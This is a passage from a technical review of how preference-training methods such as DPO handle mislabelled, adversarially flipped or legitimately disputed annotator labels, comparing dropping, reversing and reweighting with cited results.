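RSO is a preference-training method designed to sample better responses rather than to handle wrong labels. It still clearly beat DPO on two of the three models, and on those two it also did better than four methods designed for noisy labels. RE-PO fell well below DPO on the largest model, although Cao and colleagues had reported gains of up to 7 points with it on AlpacaEval 2. A method's rank on data without added label flips is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles label errors.

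PLC-DPO wasn't better everywhere. On the smallest model, it won only 42.5% of comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, and 45.8% on prompts from HH.

The size of the improvement also depends on the judge. When Cho and colleagues repeated part of the Qwen2.5-7B evaluation with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, PLC-DPO's win rate fell from 61.4% to 56.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 76.9% to 61.3% on the small Vicuna benchmark. PLC-DPO still beat DPO, but by about half as much. ROPO scored 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2 with Claude as the judge, so dropping doubtful pairs worked about as well there as PLC-DPO's mixture of reinforcing, reversing and neutralising them.

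### Dropping, reversing and down-weighting with known flips

Luo and colleagues made the cleanest comparison of the three treatments in simulations where they knew both the true preferences and which labels were flipped. Trimmed logistic regression drops the pairs that fit worst, much as ROPO does. RW-DPO mostly down-weighted pairs when tuned on clean validation data, and reversed them when set up to recover flips. The simulated annotators made mistakes only on pairs with a clear winner. The table gives the angle between the estimated and true preferences, so smaller is better.

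| Smallest true margin of a flipped pair | Dropping | Down-weighting | Reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.112 |
| 2.5 | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| 3.5 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 0.089 |
| 4.5 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.082 |

For comparison, ordinary DPO had an error of 0.150 in the third row, and a fit to the correct labels had an error of 0.078. So treating the flips at all mattered much more than the choice of treatment. Reversing has a slight advantage when the flips are obvious, because a reversed pair adds information that a dropped pair can't, but the advantage disappears when they are less obvious. Luo and colleagues found that the harm from reversing even a few intact labels outweighed the benefit of reversing a flipped one.

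The treatments differ more when the labels are correct. Another measure in the simulations, relative error, also counts mistakes in how strong a preference is. With no labels flipped, relative error was 0.162 for DPO, 0.178 for RW-DPO, 0.250 for PLC-DPO and 0.722 for trimming. With 20% of labels flipped at random, it was 0.563 for DPO and about 0.3 for the other three.

Trimming does badly on correct labels because it removes honest disagreement. If 70 of 100 people prefer A and the developer drops the 20 labels that fit worst, all 20 will be votes for B. The remaining labels favour A by 70 to 10, so a 70% preference now looks like 87.5%. Dropping 20% of pairs is therefore reasonable for a dataset with many errors but damaging for one with few.

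### Which pairs should be dropped?

In *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026) introduced RAPPO, which removes the hardest and most ambiguous pairs during training. Their stated reason is that ambiguous pairs can dominate the gradient when the reference policy is far from what people prefer, not that the labels are wrong.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety dataset also used to test CompassDPO, RAPPO scored 0.693 for helpfulness, 34.8% above DPO. Its harmlessness figure was 0.357, 21.0% below DPO. Zhu and colleagues present this as part of a consistent set of gains, so the figure presumably measures harm and a lower value is better. In a separate test of theirs, the best version of RAPPO raised the average reward score from 1.55 to 1.68 and cut toxic responses from 6.3% to 2.3%. Three other variants of DPO had toxicity between 6.5% and 8.1%. These safety improvements are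 large, but they come from dropping hard pairs of every kind, so they show little about whether the dropped labels were wrong.

Trim-K, a defence against deliberate attacks, may drop almost the opposite pairs. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) consider an attacker who can choose up to K labels to flip. They study a simple model in which a fixed list of features describes each response. Let v be the difference between the winner's and loser's features. The pair pushes the parameters by σ(−m)βv, and after a flip it pushes them by −σ(m)βv. Since σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1, the two pushes differ by exactly βv, whatever the model has learned so far.

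The developer can therefore calculate, before training starts, how much damage flipping each pair's label could do. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the largest potential damage, and Soft-Trim-K gives them less weight. Neither method detects which labels the attacker flipped. A pair of nearly identical responses has a small v, so Trim-K keeps it, although RAPPO might drop it as ambiguous. Trim-K may remove a pair of very different responses even when its label is obviously correct.

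Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far an attack can shift the gradient after trimming. The limit is the sum of two parts, one for the attacked pairs that survive and one for the useful information that trimming removes. Suppose K is 500 in a dataset of 10,000 pairs, the top 500 pairs have an average potential damage of 1.5 (in units of β), and the next pair has 1.0. Without a defence, the attacker could shift the average gradient by at most 0.075. Trimming lowers the attack's part to 0.053, but the general limit on the lost information adds 0.125, for a total of 0.178.

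The general bound for trimming is never lower than the bound for leaving the data alone, so the proof alone doesn't justify trimming. The actual loss of information will often be much smaller than its bound, and Yang and colleagues say that their bounds don't rank the methods. In their experiments on SHP, HH and UltraFeedback, trimming helped most when the attacker had concentrated on high-impact pairs. It might completely miss an attacker who flipped 500 ordinary pairs about one company's products.

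### Reversing a quarter of the labels

The largest reversal of real labels was done to prepare data for another experiment. To get cleaner versions of two human-labelled datasets, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, trained a reward model on all the original labels and reversed every label that it contradicted. This changed 25% of the labels in HH (about 40,000 of 161,000 training pairs) and 20% of those in TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries (about 19,000 of 93,000).

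They then trained Qwen2.5-3B with DPO on both versions of each dataset. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the trained models' responses with those of the model before preference training, on 4,000 test prompts per dataset.

| Labels used for DPO | HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original human labels | 51.0 | 59.4 |
| Reversed where the reward model disagreed | 55.7 | 60.2 |
| Relabelled by RLTHF | 58.1 | 62.3 |

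Sampling error is about 0.8 points for each figure, so the gain of 4.7 points on HH is well beyond it, but the gain of 0.8 points on TL;DR is not. Xu and colleagues infer that reversal corrected more labels than it spoiled, which is possible, particularly for HH, whose labels are known to be noisy. But reversal also makes every label agree with a single reward model, and a small model may learn more from consistent labels even if some are wrong. Training without the contradicted pairs would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

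The last row of the table suggests that consistent labels help DPO. In RLTHF, a language model first labels the pairs, and a reward model is trained on those labels. People then check some of the pairs where the reward model contradicts the label, while the most strongly contradicted labels are flipped without a check. After several rounds, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset. Xu and colleagues treated the reversed human labels as the truth and used them in place of answers from human checkers. The final reward models agreed with these labels on only 89.6% of test pairs from HH and 88.0% from TL;DR, yet DPO did better with the reward models' labels than with the reversed human labels. Xu and colleagues attribute this to less noise and bias in the data their reward model learned from.

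Their experiments also show that a model can achieve little by correcting itself. The table gives the reward model's accuracy before and after five rounds, starting from GPT-4o mini's labels.

| Version of RLTHF | HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0 | 74.7 |
| No human checks | 75.7 | 75.2 |
| Human checks at normal weight, doubtful pairs kept | 75.8 | 76.0 |
| Human checks repeated four times, doubtful pairs left out | 87.7 | 83.7 |

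Without human checks, five rounds of self-correction gained less than a point. Adding the checks at normal weight hardly helped either, because the unchecked labels outnumbered them. The large improvement came from repeating each checked label four times, equivalent to a weight of 4, and leaving out many of the doubtful pairs in the early rounds. Repeating the checked labels eight times gave worse results than four. These results are some of the clearest evidence that reliability weights can matter in practice, although they come from training a reward model, not from DPO. The weights reflected outside evidence, whereas RW-DPO and PLC-DPO rely on the model's own margins.

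The accuracies are probably too high, because the labels treated as correct came from a reward model and should be unusually easy for another reward model of the same kind to learn.

### Hard pairs can still contain good answers

Before dropping a doubtful pair, a developer should consider what else the model could learn from it. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied pairs whose two responses have nearly equal quality scores. Language models assigned these scores when the dataset was built. The "margin" in the title is the gap between the two scores, not the DPO margin. In UltraFeedback, about half of all pairs have a gap below 1 point.

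They first confirmed that DPO works poorly on such pairs by training Llama 3 8B on three sets of 5,000 pairs, with large, medium and small gaps. The results got steadily worse as the gap shrank. Their method, MixDPO, therefore uses DPO only on the pairs with larger gaps, in order from easiest to hardest. For the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5, it uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the chosen response.

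| Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.7 | 10.2 | 3.9 | 4.82 |
| DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 | 5.94 |
| SelectiveDPO, which drops hard pairs | 8.9 | 30.4 | 20.5 | 5.82 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 | 6.17 |

MixDPO scored highest on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench but below DPO on Arena-Hard. In a more controlled comparison, Pang and colleagues ran the same DPO stage and then either stopped, leaving out the hard pairs, or trained the model to imitate the preferred responses in those pairs. Imitation gave a clearly higher length-corrected win rate.

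Imitation uses the winning response and ignores the losing one, so training on hard pairs this way doesn't show that their labels are reliable. If both responses are good, the model can learn from either, so a flipped label does almost no harm. Dropping such a pair mainly wastes a good response, which the developer can keep while ignoring the doubtful preference.

The benefit is also limited to the closest pairs. When Pang and colleagues raised the cut-off from a gap of 0.5 to 1.5, the number of pairs used for imitation rose from 7,387 to about 30,700, and the length-corrected win rate fell to 3.8%, almost exactly the model's starting rate. Pairs with a moderate gap evidently contain preferences that DPO can use.

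### What happens to length, safety and distance?

A model can raise its win rate just by writing longer answers. Luo and colleagues don't report response lengths, so it's unclear whether length contributed to RW-DPO's lead. Xu and colleagues told their judge to prefer concise answers, which reduces the effect of length but doesn't measure it.

On Llama 3 8B, SelectiveDPO's raw win rate was 14 points higher than DPO's, but its length-corrected win rate was slightly lower. This is what one would expect if dropping hard pairs had made the answers longer but no better. On Mistral 7B, its raw win rate was slightly higher than DPO's and its length-corrected win rate was lower. On an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, SelectiveDPO did far worse than DPO on both measures, so its effects vary with the starting model.

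Dropping doubtful pairs has the best results on safety, where RAPPO greatly reduced toxic responses. It isn't clear whether reversing or down-weighting them would do the same, because Luo and colleagues didn't measure safety, and Xu and colleagues asked their judge for a single verdict on helpfulness and harmlessness together. A model could get a better verdict by becoming much more helpful but slightly less safe.

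Luo and colleagues don't report how far each method in their benchmark moved the model from the reference policy, which is probably the most useful missing measurement. All the methods used the same β, but they could still have moved the model by different amounts. If RW-DPO and PLC-DPO did better because they moved the model further, a developer could get some of the same benefit by training for longer or lowering β, without judging any labels. Yang and colleagues bound how far an attack can move a policy, but they measure from a model trained on clean labels rather than from the reference policy.

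### No direct test against engagement weights

No published experiment seems to have trained DPO on the same pairs once with reliability weights and once with engagement weights. None of the methods in this comparison uses engagement. VPO comes closest because it builds its soft labels from Reddit votes, but it was never compared with a version that simply gives popular winners more weight.

Such a test wouldn't be hard to run on SHP. A researcher could keep every label the same and train one model with equal weights, one with weights based on how likely each label is to be right, and one with weights proportional to the preferred answer's votes. Two more models, trained with the same weights shuffled among the pairs, would show how much of any effect came from uneven weighting alone. Experts, rather than Reddit users or a reward model, should check the answers for accuracy. The researcher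 should compare the models at equal distances from the reference policy, because otherwise one might do best just because it had moved furthest.

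## When does weighting by reliability mislead?

Weighting by reliability treats a label as probably wrong if it disagrees with the other labels or with the model. This works well for random errors. But it misleads when people want different things, because an honest minority looks careless, and when most annotators make the same mistake, because the wrong label looks well supported.

### A minority taste can look like incompetence

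Suppose ten annotators label every pair in a dataset. In half the pairs, both answers are correct, but one is short and the other is detailed. Seven annotators always choose the short answer and three always choose the detailed one. In the other half, one answer contains a factual error, and each annotator picks the correct answer 90% of the time.

Dawid and Skene's annotator model assumes that every pair has one true answer. The majority always prefers the short answer, so the model treats the short answer as the true one and scores annotators by how often they agree with it. The last column shows how much one vote adds to the log-odds of the answer it supports.

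| Annotators | Agreement on length | Agreement on facts | Estimated reliability | Weight of a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven who prefer short answers | 100% | 90% | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Three who prefer detailed answers | 0% | 90% | 0.45 | −0.20 |

The three annotators know the facts as well as the others do, but they score below chance, so the model treats their votes as slight evidence for the opposite answer, even on factual questions. When votes on length split 70 to 30, the model assigns near certainty to the short answer being better.

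Although RE-PO, which estimates reliability during DPO training, can in principle represent a divided population, on the pairs about length alone it fits the labels best by treating everyone as preferring short answers and three annotators as always recording the opposite. This gives the labels a probability of 1, which is higher than any model with a 70 to 30 split in preferences can give them. Once an annotator's estimated reliability falls below one half, RE-PO trains the model towards the answer that the annotator rejected.

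Some real annotators may have received low reliability scores for honest disagreement. When Cao and colleagues ran RE-PO on MultiPref, a group of annotators ended with low scores even when everyone started at 0.99. Cao and colleagues concluded that the method had identified noisy annotators. But honest dissenters would get low scores too, because their labels would also conflict with the model's preferences.

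Huang and colleagues' RGPO method infers a single true preference for each pair, although they note that annotators disagree especially on controversial or subjective topics. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that annotators disagree on over 30% of the examples in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets used to test RGPO, and that error alone explains less than a quarter of those cases. If so, most of the disagreement that RGPO is meant to resolve has some other cause, such as an ambiguous prompt or a difference in taste.

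Some developers want the majority's taste and will accept this. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) adapts DPO for image models to counter minority preferences, whether they come from mistakes or from subjective views. That goal is defensible for a product with one audience, but it is a choice about whom to please, not a correction of errors.

### Ordinary DPO follows Borda count

DPO isn't neutral between people with different preferences, even without reliability weights. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved that, with enough data, DPO on pooled labels ranks responses by a voting rule called Borda count. A response's Borda count here is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative from the dataset.

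They compare this with ranking responses by their average hidden Bradley-Terry score across people. In one example, three equally common types of reader judge summaries of different lengths. The last row below, calculated from the example's scores, gives the share of comparisons that each length wins against the other two.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A's score | 0 | 1 | 4 |
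| Type B's score | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C's score | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average score | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Comparisons won | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average score, but it narrowly wins the most comparisons, so DPO ranks it first. A vote records which summary a reader prefers but not by how much, so the strong preferences of types A and B count for little more than the mild preference of type C.

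Borda count also depends on which alternatives are in the dataset. In another of their examples, two types of user disagree about responses 1 and 2, and neither type ranks response 3 first. Raising response 3's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% makes DPO switch from response 2 to response 1. Shirali and colleagues also analysed 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of them and the top choice for 136.

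Giving less weight to pairs that contain a certain response is much like sampling that response less often. Reliability weights can therefore change which of two other responses DPO prefers, even if every annotator labels honestly.

The average score isn't obviously a better target, though. In the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of 4 means only that a person chooses one response 98% of the time, so someone with a consistent but trivial preference for short answers could have a larger gap than someone who cares deeply but finds the choice difficult. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that how to combine people's preferences is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

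### What annotator information can and cannot repair

Shirali and colleagues also proved that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average score from anonymous labels, however many there are. In one of their examples, nine-tenths of people slightly prefer response 2 to response 1, by 0.5, while the remaining tenth find response 2 offensive and prefer response 1 by 10.5. Response 1 has the higher average score, but response 2 gets 56% of the votes. Response 2 would also get 56% if everyone preferred it by 0.24, so the pooled labels can't distinguish the two populations.

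If the developer has pairs of labels known to come from the same annotator, she can estimate how much people's preferences vary and add a correction to DPO. In a small simulation by Shirali and colleagues, this moved the policy closer to the one with the best average score, but the correction is only approximate.

An exact solution is possible if every type of user labels every pair. It uses only the pairs on which all types agree, because the odds of a unanimous vote depend on the sum of everyone's score gaps. Suppose nine people from the majority above and one from the minority vote on responses 1 and 2. The gaps add up to 9 × 0.5 − 10.5 = −6, so a unanimous vote is about 400 times as likely to favour response 1 as response 2. But all ten would agree on response 1 only about once in 6,400 votes.

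Shirali and colleagues proved that when there are more than three types of user, there is no better loss that also uses the contested pairs, at least among losses that depend on the responses only through the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give them. A developer who wants to use all the data can instead train a separate reward model for each type, average their scores, relabel the pairs and then run DPO. This requires knowing each annotator's type and takes more computation.

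A test of the unanimous-pairs method on Llama 3 8B used simulated users who preferred long, short or medium text. The DPO-trained model's ranking agreed with the average score on 67.4% of test pairs when each label came from a random user, and on 71.7% with the unanimous-pairs method. But the simulation redrew the three users' votes on each pair until they agreed, so the method lost no data. Real annotators with firm views would rarely agree just because they were asked again.

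### How to tell disagreement from carelessness

A developer still has to remove careless annotators, but the usual filters often remove dissenters instead. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three of these filters in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, using two datasets that include known spammers. The spammers were 19 of the 123 people who judged chatbot conversations for safety in one dataset, and 40 of the 207 crowd workers who answered an opinion survey in the other.

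The filters worked best when they removed very few people. Every filter moved the average labels away from those of the genuine annotators once it removed more than about 5% of annotators, even though 15 to 19% were spammers. On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than a rule that removed nobody.

Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. The few who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, so their answers were less random than those of genuine annotators. Filters based on agreement can miss these spammers, because someone who always answers "not harmful" will usually agree with the majority if most items are harmless. The equivalent in preference data might be an annotator who always picks the longer answer without reading either one.

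Asking people to judge the same pair again reveals random clicking but not a fixed habit. The three annotators who like detail would repeat their choices, and so would someone who always clicks on the longer answer. A developer can tell the two apart by adding pairs in which the longer answer is plainly false, since people who value detail should reject it and someone who clicks by length will still choose it.

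Reading behaviour may also help distinguish differences of opinion from low confidence and poor work, as *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) proposes. The paper used mouse tracking to record which parts of each response annotators read. Those who read less of a response didn't disagree more, which is some evidence against treating disagreement as a sign of carelessness.

### Inconsistent annotators and harm ratings

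In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure whether annotators have stable preferences. They looked for cases where one person had rated two very similar prompts, or the same exchange twice, and called the ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings were inconsistent in 20% of cases in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, and 36% in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are.

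Some of the inconsistencies are hard to defend. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. But the PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was meant to be more harmful than the other, so a gap of 15 points could be a correct judgement.

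More consistent annotators also tended to rate prompts as more harmful. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65, and the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points higher on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

The filter may have removed noise. Random answers pull ratings towards the middle of the scale, so careless annotators would seem lenient about harmful prompts even if they weren't. For example, if a prompt deserves an 80 and someone answers at random a third of the time, their average rating will be 70.

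On the other reading, the filter changed the values being taught. An annotator who rates almost everything near 100 has less room to be inconsistent than one who sees many prompts as borderline. A filter for consistency would then favour these stricter annotators, and a model trained on their ratings would probably refuse more requests.

Ratings of plainly harmless prompts could help decide between these explanations. If inconsistent annotators are answering at random, they should rate such prompts as more harmful than other people do. If they are lenient, their harm ratings should be as low as other people's or lower. Both explanations may be partly right, and the −0.65 correlation can't separate them.

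Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves reward models. They found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so filtering might not remove any particular group. But it could still remove a point of view shared by people from many groups.

### When most annotators make the same mistake

Consistent labels can still be wrong if annotators share a bias. Suppose five annotators judge pairs in which the longer answer is better 70% of the time. Four always choose the longer answer, so they agree with each other even on the 30% of pairs where they are wrong. The fifth checks the facts and is always right.

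| Annotators | True reliability | Estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Four who choose the longer answer | 70% | 100% |
| One who checks the facts | 100% | 70% |

The annotator model's reliability estimates are the reverse of the true ones. The votes would be the same if longer answers were always better and the fifth annotator were wrong on 30% of pairs, so we can't tell from agreement data alone which case is true.

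The language model's confidence doesn't reveal the bias either, because a model trained on these labels will also prefer longer answers. Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO would therefore leave the biased labels at full weight and mostly reduce the weight of the fifth annotator's correct ones. The same checks could also miss a bias towards agreeing with the user.

Language models that act as judges are especially likely to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that a panel of judges can average out independent noise but protects less against shared failures. By a standard formula, if the errors of n equally good judges have a correlation of ρ, averaging their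 scores reduces error only as much as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more judges can't raise that number above two.

In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people and five language models compared 30 pairs of responses. One response in each pair used markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. The people preferred the formatted version in 57% of their verdicts, while four of the five models preferred it almost every time. A method that scored judges by their agreement with one another would have rated the fifth model, GPT-4o, the least reliable of the five on these pairs, even though it was the closest to the people. The human sample is tiny and one of the two people was an author, but the gap is too large to be mostly chance.

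Adding a model with different training data doesn't guarantee an independent judgement. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied a reward model trained partly on Anthropic's HH dataset, and found that in 26% of pairs it still gave a higher score to the response that people had rejected. They then had GPT-4 Turbo judge which responses were more helpful or harmless. When it had a preference, its choice matched people's in 86% of the pairs where the reward model had matched them both before and after training on HH, but in only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had differed from them both times.

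The two models might have found real errors in the human labels, but Revel and colleagues suspect that the models represent helpfulness and harmlessness in the same way. They also warn about circularity when language models assess other language models. We can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

Statistical methods can at least allow for the second explanation. *CARE* (2026) models hidden factors, such as verbosity, that influence several judges at once. *JABER* (2026) tracks the possibility that judges agree because of a shared bias, and updates it as new judgements arrive. These methods should be less overconfident than one that treats each vote as independent. But they still need an assumption or outside evidence to determine whether a factor that influences all the judges is a bias or part of what makes an answer good.

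### What outside checks can find

An outside check needs answers from a source that doesn't share the bias. More human labels of the same kind won't work because, as *AltRA-Test* (2026) notes, a language model that repeats people's errors will agree with their labels.

The cheapest way to test annotators for length bias is to use questions with verifiable answers. From mathematics problems with known solutions, or programming tasks with tests, a developer can build 400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, with the wrong answer longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half. If annotators choose the wrong answer 30% of the time when it is longer and 10% when it is shorter, length accounts for a difference of 20 percentage points, give or take about 8. A similar test for flattery would keep the answers the same and reverse the user's stated opinion in the prompt. If annotators'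 choices follow the user's opinion on a factual question, they are rewarding agreement.

These tests measure a bias only where the truth is easy to check. Length may sway people more easily in medical advice than in code. For subjects like medicine, the developer needs experts to check each claim against sources rather than just pick the answer they prefer, because experts may also like long, fluent answers.

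Experts are much less useful when a pair has no right answer. A doctor can say which response gives the wrong dose, but not whether a patient should prefer a short response to a detailed one. If an expert decides questions of taste, the expert's preference replaces the annotators'.

### Protecting legitimate disagreement

Estimating reliability within groups can keep a minority's preferences. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a model that gives each group of annotators its own true answer to each item and scores people against their own group. In the earlier example, all ten annotators would then count as reliable on length. In simulations with an 80% majority and a 20% minority, the model's estimates of annotators' competence correlated with their true competence at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for a model that assumed a single true answer to each item.

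The simulations suited the method, because everyone in a group had the same opinions and the groups were known in advance. The method also needs many more labels for small groups. With five labels per item, it was 92% accurate for a minority that made up 30% of annotators, but a minority of 10% would have needed more than 15 labels per item for the same accuracy. On real data, classifiers trained on the method's labels were better at predicting what different groups consider polite, but not what they find offensive. Ivey and colleagues think the differences over offensiveness didn't match the group divisions.

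Allowing too many groups is also risky. If the developer forms groups from annotators' behaviour, people who always click on the longer answer could be treated as a group with its own correct answers, and so could an attacker's accounts. Groups should therefore be based on something other than the labels, and factual claims should have the same answer for every group.

Soft labels are simpler, because the developer can give the contested pairs a target of 0.7 without knowing who belongs to which group. This preserves the split in the margin, which settles at 0.85, but not in the model's answers. With β = 0.1, a margin of 0.85 means a shift of 8.5 in log-probability, so if the two answers were equally likely at first, the short one becomes about 4,800 times as likely as the detailed one. The three people who want detail would almost never get it unless they asked for it or the developer trained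 a separate model for them. Soft labels also don't correct shared errors, because the target reflects how many people made the mistake.

A developer can audit whose labels lose weight, whatever weighting method she uses. If she used the estimated reliabilities from the first example as weights, the three annotators who prefer detail would fall from 30% to 17% of the total weight. She should calculate these shares for each annotator, topic and type of response, and examine a sample of the labels that lost the most weight. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) recommends keeping every annotator's original labels under a persistent anonymous identifier, and the audit is impossible without such records.

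Higher agreement after filtering does not show that the audit is unnecessary. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that the standard measures reward removing dissenters. In the example, dropping the three annotators would raise agreement between pairs of annotators on length from 53% to 100% without correcting any errors.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends retraining or filtering annotators if the audit finds that they didn't follow the instructions, and improving the instructions if the audit finds that the instructions were ambiguous or left the choice to personal values. If the instructions had said whether users wanted short or detailed answers, the ten annotators might have agreed.

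An audit can sometimes expose a shared error as well. Of the five annotators who judged long and short answers, only the one who checked the facts would lose weight, and an expert who examined her disputed labels would find them all correct. But if all five had chosen the longer answer, an audit of the labels that lost weight would not have revealed the error.
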